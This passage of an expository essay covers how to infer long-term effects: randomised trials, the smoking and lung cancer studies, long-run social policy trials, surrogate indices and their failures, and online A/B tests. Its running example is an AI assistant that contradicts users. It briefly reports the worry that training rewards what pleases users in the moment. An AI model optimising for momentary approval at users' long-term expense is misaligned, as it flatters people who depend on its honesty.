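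Randomisation also helps little when an AI acts only once for a whole society, such as by recommending a new national school curriculum. The AI could decide by coin toss, but randomisation balances other causes only across many random choices. With a single choice, the AI has to compare the country with its own past or with its neighbours, and both comparisons depend on the assumptions that failed in LaLonde's test.

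### Tracing an outcome to a behaviour

Google researchers Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that current AI training methods reward whatever satisfies people in the moment, even if repeated use weakens their skills, relationships or independence. They want developers to use evidence about these slow effects when training models. But they note that long-run outcomes are hard to attribute to particular model behaviours, because many other personal, social and environmental factors also affect users.

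A randomised trial controls for those other influences, but it solves only part of the attribution problem. If developers assign one group to a new model and another to the old one, they can learn which model leaves people better off, but not which difference between the models mattered. The two may differ in how they flatter, explain, refuse, joke and disagree. Pandora separated the effect of the number of advertising breaks from that of the number of ads in each by varying the two independently, and found that the total number of ads mattered most. Doing this with an assistant requires a way to change how often it disagrees without also changing its tone or accuracy. Denton and colleagues call for new ways to turn long-term evidence into training objectives, but they leave this problem open.

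### How researchers established that smoking causes lung cancer

Researchers can sometimes identify a long-term effect without a randomized experiment. They established that smoking causes lung cancer, even though the disease usually takes decades to develop and nobody ever assigned people at random to smoke for life. In 1950, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill reported that patients in London hospitals with lung cancer were more likely to be smokers than similar patients without it. From 1951, they followed about 40,000 British doctors and found that the heavier smokers died of lung cancer more often.

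The statistician Ronald Fisher objected that a gene might make people both more likely to smoke and more likely to get cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 that smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. A gene could explain this whole difference only if it were at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and nobody knew of such a gene. If more than one in nine non-smokers had the gene, that ratio would be impossible, because more than 100 percent of smokers would need to have it.

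The same reasoning does not let the assistant's developers rule out confounding. A trait that raises satisfaction by half a standard deviation could produce a false effect of 0.01 standard deviations if it were only two percentage points more common among choosers than among non-choosers. Many traits could differ by that much, and the developers would not have records of all of them.

Besides the size of the effect, several other things helped researchers show that smoking causes lung cancer. The disease is rare among people who have never smoked, so other causes accounted for few cases. Doctors could diagnose it, and nobody disputed that it was bad. People remembered roughly how much they had smoked, and the amount varied greatly, so researchers could see that the risk rose with the dose. The risk was also lower among people who had quit than among those who kept smoking. Tar from cigarette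 smoke caused tumours in mice, and this evidence did not depend on who chose to smoke. Cigarettes changed over the years, but far less than an AI assistant does, so studies of people who had started smoking decades earlier still applied to new smokers.

An assistant that made a rare and recognisable illness ten times as common would probably leave evidence like that linking smoking to lung cancer, and researchers could find it without a randomised trial. A change of 0.01 standard deviations in life satisfaction has almost none of the features that made that link detectable. Even with all of them, researchers found the link late, since cigarettes had been popular for decades by 1950.

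## What long-run trials of social policy have found

Governments also change millions of lives without knowing what the long-term effects will be. Social scientists have tried for decades to help them learn from the results, and their trials are the closest anyone has come to learning what to do from long-term effects. Researchers choose at random who gets a new programme, follow both those who got it and those who didn't for years, and advise governments to keep whatever worked.

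The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in *Reforms as experiments* (1969) that countries should try out reforms, measure the results, and then keep, change or drop them. He later called a country that did this an experimenting society. AcaWiki's *The Experimenting Society* records his complaint that economists and decision theorists extrapolate from past science but rarely use decisions already carried out to correct it.

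One of Campbell's examples was a crackdown on speeding in Connecticut, which began after 324 people died on the state's roads in 1955. Deaths fell to 284 in 1956, and the governor credited the crackdown with saving 40 lives. But 1955 had been an unusually bad year, and a more ordinary year usually follows an extreme one even without any intervention, which statisticians call *regression to the mean*. An AI that changed its behaviour whenever people were doing unusually badly would make the same mistake by crediting those changes with their recovery.

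Campbell expected politics to interfere with the evaluation of reforms. An official who has promised that a reform will work is in political trouble if an evaluation shows that it didn't, so most administrators prefer evaluations whose results they can control. Campbell wanted officials to stress how serious the problem was and promise to try something else if the first reform failed. The developers of an AI also have careers to protect, even if the AI does not.

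By 1976 Campbell was writing mostly about the problems with evaluation. He had also noticed what is now known as Campbell's law: the more a government relies on a number to make decisions, the more people will distort both the number and the work it is supposed to measure.

### Rossi's iron law

In 1987 the sociologist Peter Rossi summed up two decades of results as a set of half-joking laws in *The Iron Law of Evaluation and Other Metallic Rules*. The iron law is that the expected net (causal) effect of any large social programme is zero. According to the stainless steel law, better-designed evaluations are more likely to find no effect. This makes sense if existing differences between groups show up as effects in weak designs, as they did with many of the methods in LaLonde's test.

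Rossi himself called this view "dramatic but slightly overdrawn" (quoted by the Center for Global Development), and Besharov (2024), in *Program Evaluation’s Path to Greater Policy Relevance*, describes the laws as humorous overstatement. Still, the evidence behind them is fairly strong. In 2010, Jon Baron and Isabel Sawhill reviewed ten randomised trials of entire federal programmes, and in nine of them the programme had weak positive effects or none. Brown (2023), in *2020 Rossi Award Lecture*, thinks the iron law is somewhat overstated but agrees that failures far outnumber successes and that the benefits are rarely large.

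The best evidence against the iron law comes from programmes for children. In 2020 the economists Nathaniel Hendren and Ben Sprung-Keyser compared 133 American policies and found that spending on poor children's health and education had often paid for itself, because the children later earned more and paid more tax. Many of their estimates came from studies without random assignment, so the stainless steel law may apply to some of them. But many of the trials behind the iron law followed people for only a few years, and would have missed any benefits or harm that came later.

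### Counselling for boys in Massachusetts

The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, founded in 1935, tried to keep boys from poor neighbourhoods out of trouble. It included 506 boys aged 5 to 13 (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022, *Cohort Profile*). Staff matched them in pairs and tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair got help. The criminologist Joan McCord (1990), in *Crime in Moral and Social Contexts*, notes that the study didn't rely on volunteers and included well-behaved boys as well as difficult ones. For about five years, counsellors visited the boys' homes, arranged tutoring and medical care, and sent some of the boys to summer camp.

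Follow-ups in 1948 and 1956 found no difference in crime between the two groups. McCord traced nearly all of the men again in the 1970s, when they were in their forties, and published the results in *A thirty-year follow-up of treatment effects* (1978). Two-thirds of those who had received help said it had done them good. But according to Northeastern University's summary of the findings, the helped men were more likely than the control group to have committed two or more crimes, to have become alcoholics or mentally ill, and to have died before 35. McCord compared the groups on many outcomes, so some of these differences may be due to chance, but none of the significant differences favoured the programme.

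Nobody knows which part of the programme did the harm, because each boy received a mixture of services. McCord suggested that the boys had come to depend on outside help, or to expect too much of life. Later she and her colleagues suspected the summer camps, where troublesome boys could learn from one another. By the fourth follow-up, published in 2019, most of the men had died, and the researchers no longer found a difference in mortality.

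### Two preschool programmes

The Perry Preschool project began in Ypsilanti, Michigan, in 1962, with 123 poor Black children who had low IQ scores. Staff assigned 58 to the programme and 65 to a control group, mostly at random, although they moved a few children between groups afterwards. Most of the programme group attended for two school years, and a teacher visited each family at home every week.

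At age 5 the programme group was about 12 IQ points ahead of the control group, but that lead had almost gone by age 8. An evaluator who stopped there might reasonably have called the project a failure. By age 40, however, 36 percent of the programme group had been arrested five or more times, against 55 percent of the control group, and their median earnings were about $20,800 a year, against $15,300.

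The Perry trial had so few children that it could reliably detect only effects of about half a standard deviation or more. That threshold is fifty times the effect in the example of the assistant that contradicts its users. The trial produced findings only because its effects were very large or because chance made them look large.

Tennessee tested whether a statewide programme could get such results. Its Voluntary Pre-K gives four-year-olds from low-income families a school year of at least five and a half hours a day, with licensed teachers and no more than 20 children in a class. *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior* (Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues, 2022) followed 2,990 children who applied to 79 sites in 2009 and 2010. These sites had more applicants than places and chose at random whom to admit. Around 90 percent of the children still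 appeared in the state's school records in sixth grade, when they were about 12.

At the end of the pre-K year, the children with places were ahead of the control group, especially in early literacy. A year later, most of that lead was gone. By third grade they were behind in mathematics and science, and by sixth grade they were behind in reading too, and the gaps were larger. They also broke school rules more often, and 11.7 percent of those who had attended were in special education, compared with 8.4 percent of those who hadn't.

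Durkin and colleagues can explain the fading more easily than the reversal. Pre-K teaches skills that children can fully master, such as the 26 letters of the alphabet, and other children catch up in kindergarten. To explain the losses, the researchers suggest that adults have to control a class of 20 four-year-olds so closely that the children may not learn to control themselves. Some of the gap in special education may exist because pre-K gave schools an extra year to identify children, who then tended to keep the label. Both groups went on to schools of similar quality, so later schooling doesn't explain the losses.

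The researchers went on to follow the children through high school, but the pandemic began just before most of them got there. According to the Institute of Education Sciences' *Children's Longitudinal Development from Pre-K through High School as Disrupted by COVID-19*, the team then focused on how school closures had affected the children, and pre-K's long-term effects became a secondary question.

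### Moving out of public housing

Between 1994 and 1998, the Moving to Opportunity experiment divided about 4,600 families in public housing in Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York into three groups. The first group got housing vouchers they could use only in neighbourhoods where fewer than 10 percent of people were poor, the second got ordinary vouchers, and the third got none. Slightly under half of the first group used the voucher to move.

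Evaluators looked at the families after four to seven years and again after ten to fifteen. The parents who had moved were healthier and happier, but they earned no more than the control group. The children did no better at school. Many people had expected better neighbourhoods to lead to better jobs, so the experiment became known as a disappointment.

In 2015 Raj Chetty, Nathaniel Hendren and Lawrence Katz looked up the children's tax records. Those who moved before age 13 earned about $3,500 a year more in their mid-twenties than similar children in the control group, a gain of 31 percent. Those who moved as teenagers gained nothing and may have lost a little, perhaps because the disruption of moving outweighed the benefit of a few years in a better area. Earlier evaluators could not have found the gain, because the youngest children had not yet started work.

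Splitting the children by age after the fact could have produced a false pattern, but the researchers had a separate reason to try it. Chetty and Hendren had studied more than five million families who moved within the United States and found that children did better the more years they spent in a good area. Using tax records also meant that hardly anyone could drop out of the follow-up, though tax offices keep no comparable record of how satisfied people are with their lives.

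### Deworming in Kenya

In 1998 a charity began giving deworming pills to pupils at 75 primary schools in Busia, a district in western Kenya. Michael Kremer and Edward Miguel divided the schools into three groups of 25, which started treatment in 1998, 1999 and 2001. They reported in 2004 that treatment had reduced absence from school by about a quarter but had not improved test scores. Untreated pupils were also healthier, because there were fewer worms to catch.

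All the schools eventually got the deworming pills, so the long-term comparison is between people who had more years of treatment and people who had fewer. A twenty-year follow-up by Kremer, Miguel and their colleagues, published in 2021, found that people who had received two or three extra years of treatment spent 14 percent more on consumption and earned 13 percent more per hour. The pills cost less than a dollar per child per year.

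Critics had by then disputed the trial for years. In 2015 a team at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine reanalysed the original data and found coding errors. Correcting them removed much of the reported benefit to more distant schools, and the team also judged the evidence on attendance to be weaker than Kremer and Miguel had claimed. Kremer and Miguel accepted the errors but defended the main result. Reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that pools results from medical trials, have found that mass deworming does little on average for children's weight, haemoglobin levels or school performance. It is hard to see how a treatment with such small effects on health could raise spending by 14 percent twenty years later. The spending estimate also just missed the usual 5 percent standard of significance.

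GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, has handled doubt about deworming's long-term effects by counting only about 13 percent of the measured gain in income. Even after this discount, deworming has still seemed good value because it costs so little. This seems a sensible way to use an uncertain long-term result, but the discount is largely a judgement about how believable the finding is, and GiveWell could not have derived it from the trial's data alone.

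### Monthly cash for mothers

*The Effect of a Monthly Unconditional Cash Transfer on Children’s Development* (Noble, Magnuson and colleagues, 2025) reports on Baby's First Years, a trial that is still under way. Researchers recruited 1,000 poor mothers in American maternity wards in 2018 and 2019 and randomly assigned 400 to receive $333 a month and 600 to receive $20 a month, to spend as they liked. Earlier studies of income had led the researchers to expect a gain of at least 0.2 standard deviations in the children's development, and they chose a sample large enough to detect it.

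After four years, the higher payments came to about $16,000 per family. Mothers who received them spent more on books and toys and more time reading to their children. But the children did no better on any of the seven outcomes chosen in advance, which included language, self-control and behaviour. The higher payments also seemed to keep mothers in the study. When the children were 4, 94.7 percent of the higher-payment group provided data, compared with 87.8 percent of the other group. Adjusting for this hardly changed the results, but a gap of that size would make it very hard to trust an estimate as small as 0.01 standard deviations.

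Measurements of brain activity have been less consistent. At age 1, children in the higher-payment group showed some sign of more high-frequency activity. At age 4, Troller-Renfree, Costanzo and colleagues found in *The impact of a monthly unconditional cash transfer on child brain activity* no difference on their main measures and one difference in an exploratory analysis. The early effect may have faded or been due to chance. In September 2026, researchers reported a small difference in chemical markers on the children's DNA, which other studies have linked to slower ageing. According to DUPRI's *Cash transfers to mothers with low income may slow biological aging*, nobody yet knows whether the difference will last or affect the children's health as adults.

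Pandemic aid may also have changed what the trial was testing. In 2021 the average family in each group was entitled to about $15,000 in emergency payments and tax credits, nearly four times what the higher payments added up to in a year. An extra $313 a month may do less good for a family entitled to that much other aid. The latest plan for Baby's First Years, *Household Income and Child Development in the First Years of Life* (2026), covers further follow-ups at ages 6 and 8.

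### How often the early answer was wrong

| Trial | Early result | Late result | Years from start to late result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge-Somerville | No effect on crime | More repeat offending | 39 |
| Perry Preschool | Higher IQ, which faded | More graduates, fewer arrests | 22 |
| Tennessee pre-K | Better early literacy | Lower test scores | 13 |
| Moving to Opportunity | No effect on earnings | Higher earnings if moved young | 21 |
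| Kenyan deworming | Better attendance | Higher spending and hourly pay | 23 |
| Baby's First Years | No effect on development | Not yet known | – |

Of the five trials with a late result, only the deworming trial had an early result that pointed clearly in the same direction. In two of the others, effects appeared after early evaluators had found none, and in Tennessee a gain became a loss. (Online platforms have seen reversals too, over much shorter periods.)

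These trials are famous partly because their results were surprising, so they probably exaggerate how often early results mislead. Funders are also less likely to pay for a thirty-year follow-up of a programme that nobody argues about. But fading is well established beyond the famous cases. In a 2017 review, Drew Bailey and colleagues estimated that the average early childhood programme raised test scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation when it ended, and by less than half of that within a year. Durkin and colleagues report that nearly all such programmes help at first and that the benefits of nearly all of them fade. Reversals seem much rarer, since Durkin and colleagues know of no other long-term study of a public preschool programme that found Tennessee's pattern of losses. How often benefits emerge late is less clear, because most evaluators don't follow participants for long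 enough to find out.

The wait for a late result ranged from 13 to 39 years, which makes the ten years in the assistant example look optimistic.

### Whether results carry over

The result of a long-run trial is useful only if it still applies somewhere by the time it is available. The economist Eva Vivalt collected 635 studies of 20 kinds of programme in developing countries and tested how well other studies of the same kind of programme predicted each study's result. For a typical programme and outcome, the prediction had the right sign about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Programmes run by governments also had smaller effects than those run by charities or researchers, so a successful pilot may have less effect when a government expands it.

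A programme's apparent benefits may also not hold up over a longer follow-up or for later participants. The federal preschool programme Head Start seemed to help children born between 1976 and 1986. David Deming compared siblings and found that those who had attended did better as young adults, although their lead in test scores had faded. Durkin and colleagues report that the benefits shrank when other researchers followed the same people for longer, and that the effects were mostly negative among children who attended more recently.

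One reason is that the alternative to a programme changes. Most of Perry's control group stayed at home in the 1960s, with little to stimulate them. In a recent Boston trial, the two groups did equally well through third grade, which is unsurprising because 72 percent of the control group attended another of the city's public pre-K programmes and only about 3 percent attended no preschool. In Tennessee, though, 63 percent of the children without a place were looked after at home, so better alternatives can't explain much of the results there.

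The problem being treated can also differ. About nine in ten of the pupils tested in Busia had worms before the trial, partly because of heavy flooding, and the pills can do much less where infection is rare. Even programmes with the same purpose can have opposite effects. Like Cambridge-Somerville, a Canadian trial described in Pinker's *Early Lessons in Self-Control Bring Lifelong Benefits* set out to keep boys out of trouble. It coached highly aggressive boys in self-control, and 21 percent of them later had a criminal record, compared with 32 percent of those who weren't coached. The coached boys also earned about 20 percent more as adults.

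Some findings hold beyond the original trial. When Chicago demolished public housing in the 1990s, the children who had to leave later earned about 16 percent more than neighbours whose buildings were left standing, according to the economist Eric Chyn. This fits the later results of Moving to Opportunity, although both studies followed poor American families who left public housing in the same decade.

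### The case for running them anyway

Supporters of long-run trials can point to policies that changed. In 1997 Mexico began paying poor families to keep their children in school and take them to clinics. It introduced the payments village by village so that researchers could compare randomly chosen villages. The good results helped the programme survive a change of government, and dozens of countries copied it. The Kenyan trial helped persuade Kenya and India to deworm schoolchildren nationwide. In 2019 Congress funded a new programme to help families with vouchers move to better areas. Chalkbeat's *Students who were part of Tennessee pre-K program continue to trail peers* reports that the disappointing early findings in Tennessee contributed to a 2016 law meant to improve pre-K.

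Trials can also correct what everyone involved believes. Most of the men in Cambridge-Somerville were grateful for it, so without a control group it would probably have been judged a success. Brown argues that evaluators can learn a lot from failed programmes and from those that work only in some places. Straight Talk on Evidence, whose evaluators have reviewed thousands of studies, calls for new trials to check whether large effects can be reproduced elsewhere before governments rely on them.

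These examples make a strong case for testing policies, but in most of them people acted on early results. Mexico's programme spread because school attendance and health improved within a few years, and Kenya began deworming nationally long before the twenty-year results. Governments may also rely too heavily on past success. Vital City's *When ‘Can’t Miss’ Programs Fail* argues that requiring governments to favour programmes with good evidence may do more harm than good.

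Even a clear late result doesn't show what a government should change. Tennessee's programme still enrolled 17,501 children in 2024–25, slightly fewer than when the sixth-grade results came out. It met nine of the ten quality standards set by NIEER (2026), a research institute that wants the state to expand access. When the trial began, it also met nine of the ten standards on an older version of the list. Either the standards don't cover whatever harmed the children, or the programme has improved in ways they don't measure.

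### What evaluators still dispute

People who agree on the Tennessee data disagree about what the data imply. Dale Farran, one of the researchers, told The Hechinger Report that the results were "alarming". Steve Barnett, NIEER's director, replied that nobody knows why they happened and that it is wrong to generalise them beyond Tennessee.

Studies without random assignment have mostly found more favourable results for pre-K. NASBE's *Universal Pre-K in Tulsa* reports that former pre-K pupils were 12 percentage points more likely to be in college than other students. Zhong (2026), in *Do State-Funded Pre-K Programs Improve Long-Run Outcomes?*, used the gradual spread of pre-K across Texas and found that high-school graduation and earnings at 27 rose by about 4 percent, but only in districts that took three-year-olds as well as four-year-olds. The Tulsa gap could easily reflect which parents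 enrol their children. The Texas result is harder to dismiss because it depends on when each district started its programme, not on which families chose it.

Baby's First Years has divided people similarly. A commentary from AEI, a conservative think tank, takes the results at age 4 as evidence that free cash isn't helping poor children. An opinion article in HeraldNet replies that the study was designed to find out how income affects young children, not to evaluate a policy. Noble and colleagues allow for several explanations, including that the payments were too small, that four years is too short, and that money alone doesn't affect early development. The follow-ups at ages 6 and 8 may rule out some of these. If they also show no effect, someone could still propose waiting until the children are adults, as Perry's researchers did.

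The hardest disputes are about which outcome should count. Boston also held lotteries for its pre-K places in earlier years. Fortune (2022) reports that economists at MIT found no effect on test scores, but that children who attended were more likely to finish high school and go straight to college. If the children who attended pre-K in Tennessee eventually do the same, their low sixth-grade scores will matter much less, but otherwise the scores will look like an early sign of later problems.

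For the mothers in Moving to Opportunity, the late results are already in. Those who moved earned no more, but they were happier. Jens Ludwig and colleagues estimated in 2012 that living in a substantially less poor neighbourhood raised well-being by about as much as an extra $13,000 of income a year, for families whose incomes averaged around $20,000. Whether the vouchers worked for these women depends on whether the aim was to raise their earnings or to make their lives better, and more years of data would not decide that. (How anyone should choose such a standard is a separate problem.)

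Researchers can at least choose their outcomes before they see the results. The Baby's First Years team registered its main hypotheses within months of starting recruitment, but still had to revise them. It had planned to measure IQ at age 4, but 21 percent of the first 71 children got the lowest possible score on one of the two parts of the test. The researchers dropped that part, so they could no longer calculate an IQ for the remaining children.

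## Short-term measures used in place of long-term outcomes

Few decision-makers can wait as long as Perry's researchers did. Governments and companies usually act on earlier measures, such as test scores instead of adult earnings. A measure that replaces a later outcome is called a *surrogate*. With a good surrogate for users' life satisfaction in ten years, the assistant's developers could find out within months whether users benefit from being contradicted more.

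A short-term measure gives results sooner, but those results can mislead if the measure is a poor surrogate for the long-term outcome. In a study of Tennessee's state pre-kindergarten program, children who attended had better early literacy skills than the control group but lower test scores in sixth grade. Because of this risk, statisticians have tried to specify exactly when an early measure can replace a later one.

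### Prentice's condition

The statistician Ross Prentice gave the standard answer in 1989, with medical trials in mind. Cancer researchers want to know whether a drug prolongs life, but that can take years to find out, so they often check whether it shrinks tumours. Tumour size meets Prentice's condition if, once we know how large a patient's tumour is after treatment, learning whether she took the drug tells us nothing more about how long she will live. In symbols,

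P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

W is the treatment, S is the surrogate and Y is the late outcome. P(Y | S) is the probability of each outcome among people with a given value of the surrogate. Researchers also usually limit the comparison to people who are similar in age and other background characteristics.

This condition requires much more than a correlation. Suppose the drug shrinks tumours but also damages the heart. Among patients with equally small tumours, those who took the drug will die sooner, so tumour size fails the condition, however well it predicts survival in patients who never took the drug. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from schools. Smaller classes may raise pupils' later earnings partly by building skills that test scores don't fully capture. Two pupils with the same score can then have different prospects because one was in a smaller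 class.

### The surrogate index

One early measure rarely meets the condition, because most treatments affect people in several ways. Athey and colleagues combine many early measures into a single prediction of the late outcome, which they call a *surrogate index*. Their method uses two datasets. One is from a new experiment, where researchers know who got the treatment and have the early measures but not yet the late outcome. The other is a set of older records that include the early measures and the late outcome, but needn't show who got the treatment.

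Suppose the assistant's developers have records of people who answered a survey ten years ago and another one this year. They start by fitting a formula that predicts satisfaction now from the answers then:

predicted satisfaction = 6 + 0.3 × evenings with friends per week − 0.2 × money worries

Money worries are scored from 0 to 10. The developers then run their experiment for six months, measure both things in each group, and put the averages into the formula.

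| Group | Evenings with friends | Money worries | Predicted satisfaction in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| More contradiction | 1.98 | 3.87 | 5.82 |
| No change | 2.00 | 4.00 | 5.80 |

The blunter assistant leaves users with slightly less company and somewhat fewer money worries. The predictions differ by 0.02 points, or 0.01 standard deviations, which is the estimated ten-year effect. The developers have this estimate nine and a half years early. They also didn't have to judge for themselves whether the lost company mattered more than the relief, because the weights came from the old records.

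The index can also reduce the number of people an experiment needs, because its predictions leave out most of the chance variation from the intervening years. If the early measures account for 10 percent of the variance in later satisfaction, the predictions have a tenth of that variance. By the earlier rule for sample sizes, each group then needs about 16,000 people instead of 160,000, as long as there are enough old records to estimate the formula precisely.

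This method depends on three assumptions. First, the comparison between the groups must be fair, which random assignment ensures. Second, the early measures must together meet Prentice's condition, so the assistant's whole effect on people's satisfaction in ten years must already show in how they spend their evenings and how much they worry about money. Third, the link between the early measures and the late outcome must be the same in the old records as in the new experiment, which Athey and colleagues call *comparability*. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog illustrates how this third assumption could fail, using the example of a researcher who measures the early effects of job training in Guatemala and projects them forward with Mexican social security records.

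A formula that predicts the assistant's long-term effects from short-term measures is fitted to the decade before 2026 but has to hold for the decade after it. It may not, because an evening with friends may mean more, or less, to someone who talks to an AI every day.

Athey and colleagues point out that Prentice's condition has no testable implications when no one's record contains both the treatment and the late outcome, so the developers can't check it with these two sets of data.

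### A test on job training in California

Athey and colleagues tested their method by withholding results they already had, as LaLonde had done to test statistical adjustment. A job-training experiment in California had produced nine years of quarterly records from four places. They set aside the long-term results for Riverside, and the information about who had received the training in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. They used the records from those three places to link people's early employment, earnings and welfare payments to their later employment, and then predicted the long-term effect in Riverside.

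An estimate based on six quarters of early data came close to the true effect on employment over nine years. Its standard error was 35 percent smaller than that of the direct measurement, which would have needed a sample about 2.4 times as large to be as precise.

This is a good result, but job training suits the method unusually well. The surrogate and the outcome are nearly the same, since both include having a job. The four places were in one state during the same years. Training also ends, whereas a change to an assistant may be permanent. As Sigerson and colleagues note, a permanent change keeps affecting people after the early measurement, so it violates the classical condition by definition. For example, measures taken at six months can't capture the effects of contradiction over the next nine and a half years.

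Athey and colleagues also knew that six quarters were enough only because they had nine years of results to compare them with, so an analyst at eighteen months could not have known. They accept that the condition may be doubtful in any single case, and they propose a "library" of surrogate indices that researchers have checked against long-term results in several studies.

### Hidden causes and the surrogate paradox

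The method can fail even if the treatment has no side effects. Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments*, use the example of a streaming service. People with more free time watch more and are also more likely to keep their subscriptions. An index fitted to old records will therefore overestimate how many more subscribers the service would keep by getting people to watch more.

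The same could happen with money worries. Anxious people may worry more about money and also be less satisfied with their lives, whatever they earn. Suppose this explains most of the link between worry and satisfaction in the old records, and relieving one point of worry adds 0.04 points of satisfaction instead of 0.2. The lost evenings then outweigh the relief, so the blunter assistant does slight harm, but the index still shows a benefit of 0.02 points.

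Statisticians call it the *surrogate paradox* when a treatment improves a surrogate that correlates with good outcomes but worsens the outcome itself. Bibaut and colleagues describe how this could happen on the streaming service. The following version uses invented numbers and assumes that half the subscribers are loyal and half are wavering.

| Subscribers | Change in weekly viewing | Renewals without the change | Renewals with the change |
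|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal half | +5 hours | 95% | 95% |
| Wavering half | −1 hour | 60% | 55% |
| Everyone | +2 hours | 77.5% | 75% |

Average viewing rises, but renewals fall. The extra viewing comes from people who would have renewed anyway. No side effect explains the fall, because the change affects renewals only through viewing.

### The heart drugs in CAST

A well-known failure of a surrogate measure comes from medicine. After a heart attack, people whose hearts often produce extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. Certain drugs suppress the extra beats, and by the 1980s many doctors were prescribing them in the belief that this would save lives.

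The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats with drugs would reduce deaths. Researchers first tried the drugs on each patient and kept only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. They then randomly assigned about 1,500 of these patients to continue with one of two drugs, encainide or flecainide, or to take a placebo. Over an average of ten months, the death rate was more than twice as high on the drugs, with 63 deaths among 755 patients, compared with 26 among 743 on the placebo.

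Part of the explanation is that the drugs could themselves set off fatal rhythms, which counting extra beats did not reveal. The extra beats may also have been partly a sign of damaged heart muscle, which the drugs did not repair. Before the trial, extra beats had looked like an excellent surrogate because they predicted death, doctors had a plausible explanation for the link, and the drugs reduced them. An AI trained to reduce extra beats would have learned to prescribe these drugs.

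The deaths in CAST also came quickly enough for the researchers to stop giving patients the two drugs in 1989, less than two years after enrollment began. The assistant's developers would not have that advantage.

### Attempts to repair the method

A company that runs many experiments can deal with hidden causes, such as users' free time, by learning from those experiments instead of ordinary records. When groups are chosen at random, free time can't systematically explain why viewing rose more in one group than in another. So if the changes that raised viewing also tended to raise renewals, viewing probably caused some of those renewals.

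Most changes barely affect anything, so the differences between groups are mostly luck. A group that happens to contain more people with free time will both watch more and renew more, which brings the confounding back. Sigerson and colleagues explain that this happens even in sham experiments, where analysts shuffle the records of who got which treatment and still find strong relationships between measures. Bibaut and colleagues address the problem by splitting each experiment at random and comparing viewing in one part with renewals in the other, since the luck in the two parts is unrelated.

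*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) extends this remedy to more complicated relationships between early and late measures. Its main example assumes that an extra hour of viewing changes everyone's chance of renewing by the same amount, whatever their hidden traits. The loyal and wavering subscribers above violate that assumption. The method also needs past experiments that ran long enough to observe the late outcome.

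Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, offer a repair for researchers who have no such experiments. Suppose ability affects both how soon people find work after a training programme and how much they earn years later, and nobody can observe it directly. Hung and Chen's method needs two imperfect signs of it:

- A test score from before the training could be one. Apart from what it reveals about ability, it must have no connection with the training or with early employment.
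- A survey of people's confidence after the training could be the other. Once researchers account for ability and early employment, it must tell them nothing more about later earnings.

Roughly speaking, the two signs of the hidden trait have unrelated errors, so what they have in common reflects the trait. Researchers can use this to remove the part of the link between early employment and later earnings that comes from the trait. Hung and Chen applied the method to Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. Their estimates closely matched the experimental results where the standard index was biased.

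The new index still can't detect treatment effects that bypass the surrogate. Hung and Chen have to assume there are none, because no one in their data has both a recorded treatment and a recorded late outcome. So their method would not have revealed the danger of drugs that steadied the heart but also caused fatal rhythms. For life satisfaction, the developers would also need signs of every hidden trait that matters, and no list of those traits exists.

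### What online services have found

Surrogates have done much better at online companies, which have tested them on a large scale. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) reexamined 200 Netflix experiments with 1,098 test groups, each given an altered recommendation algorithm. They used a measure taken over members' first 14 days to predict its daily average over 63 days. The prediction and the full 63 days of data led to the same conclusion about whether a change helped, hurt or made no clear difference about 95 percent of the time.

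Much of this agreement is about changes that made no clear difference. About 79 percent of the groups showed no clear difference at two months, and about 86.5 percent showed none by the index. (Those two shares allow at most 92.5 percent agreement, so at least one of the published figures must be slightly off.) The figures for successful changes are more informative. Of the changes Netflix would have launched based on the two-week prediction, 79 percent also passed at two months, and none were significantly harmful at that point. The prediction identified 65 percent of all the changes that passed at two months.

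Zhang and colleagues argue that the speed of two-week tests makes up for the successes they miss. Netflix would need about 53 percent more two-week tests than 63-day tests to get the same gains, but it could run up to four times as many. This trade-off seems worthwhile for choosing a recommendation algorithm. However, the first 14 days make up 22 percent of the 63-day average, so the two measures agree partly because they overlap, and two months is still a short time for judging long-term effects.

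Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, tested the method over a longer period at *The Boston Globe*. They used subscribers' payments and reading over six months as surrogates to predict long-term revenue, then worked out which subscribers should get a discount. Once they had the actual 18-month revenue, they used it to work out the best plan again. The two plans performed about equally well, and the first beat a plan based on short-term measures alone. Yang and colleagues estimate that their approach was worth $4–5 million to the newspaper over three years. They say they can rule out large losses from using the surrogates, although Sigerson and colleagues caution that the comparison had little statistical power.

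Most of the 26 experts at Sigerson and colleagues' workshop, who came from 15 online platforms and four universities, thought that effects seldom change direction between the short run and the long run, and that published examples exaggerate the problem because reversals make better stories. In some support of this view, Microsoft's researchers reported in 2012 that they couldn't find any experiment in which a significant result in one direction later became significant in the other. The size of an effect is less stable than its direction. When Pinterest introduced notification badges, daily use rose by 7 percent at first but by only 2.5 percent in the long run.

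The experts named some exceptions, including changes to how a service judges the quality of its content. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of the ranking terms that favour quality. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures and were shown about 0.4 percent more posts. After two years, they were less active. Removing the terms that penalised clickbait and pages built to carry advertisements had the largest effect. YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it demoted videos it classed as trashy. Watch time was down by 0.5 percent after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's by three months.

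For the assistant, these exceptions matter more than the rule. Contradicting a user who is wrong resembles demoting clickbait, since both give people less of what pleases them now for the sake of something better. Most of the experiments behind the experts' judgement did not test this kind of trade-off.

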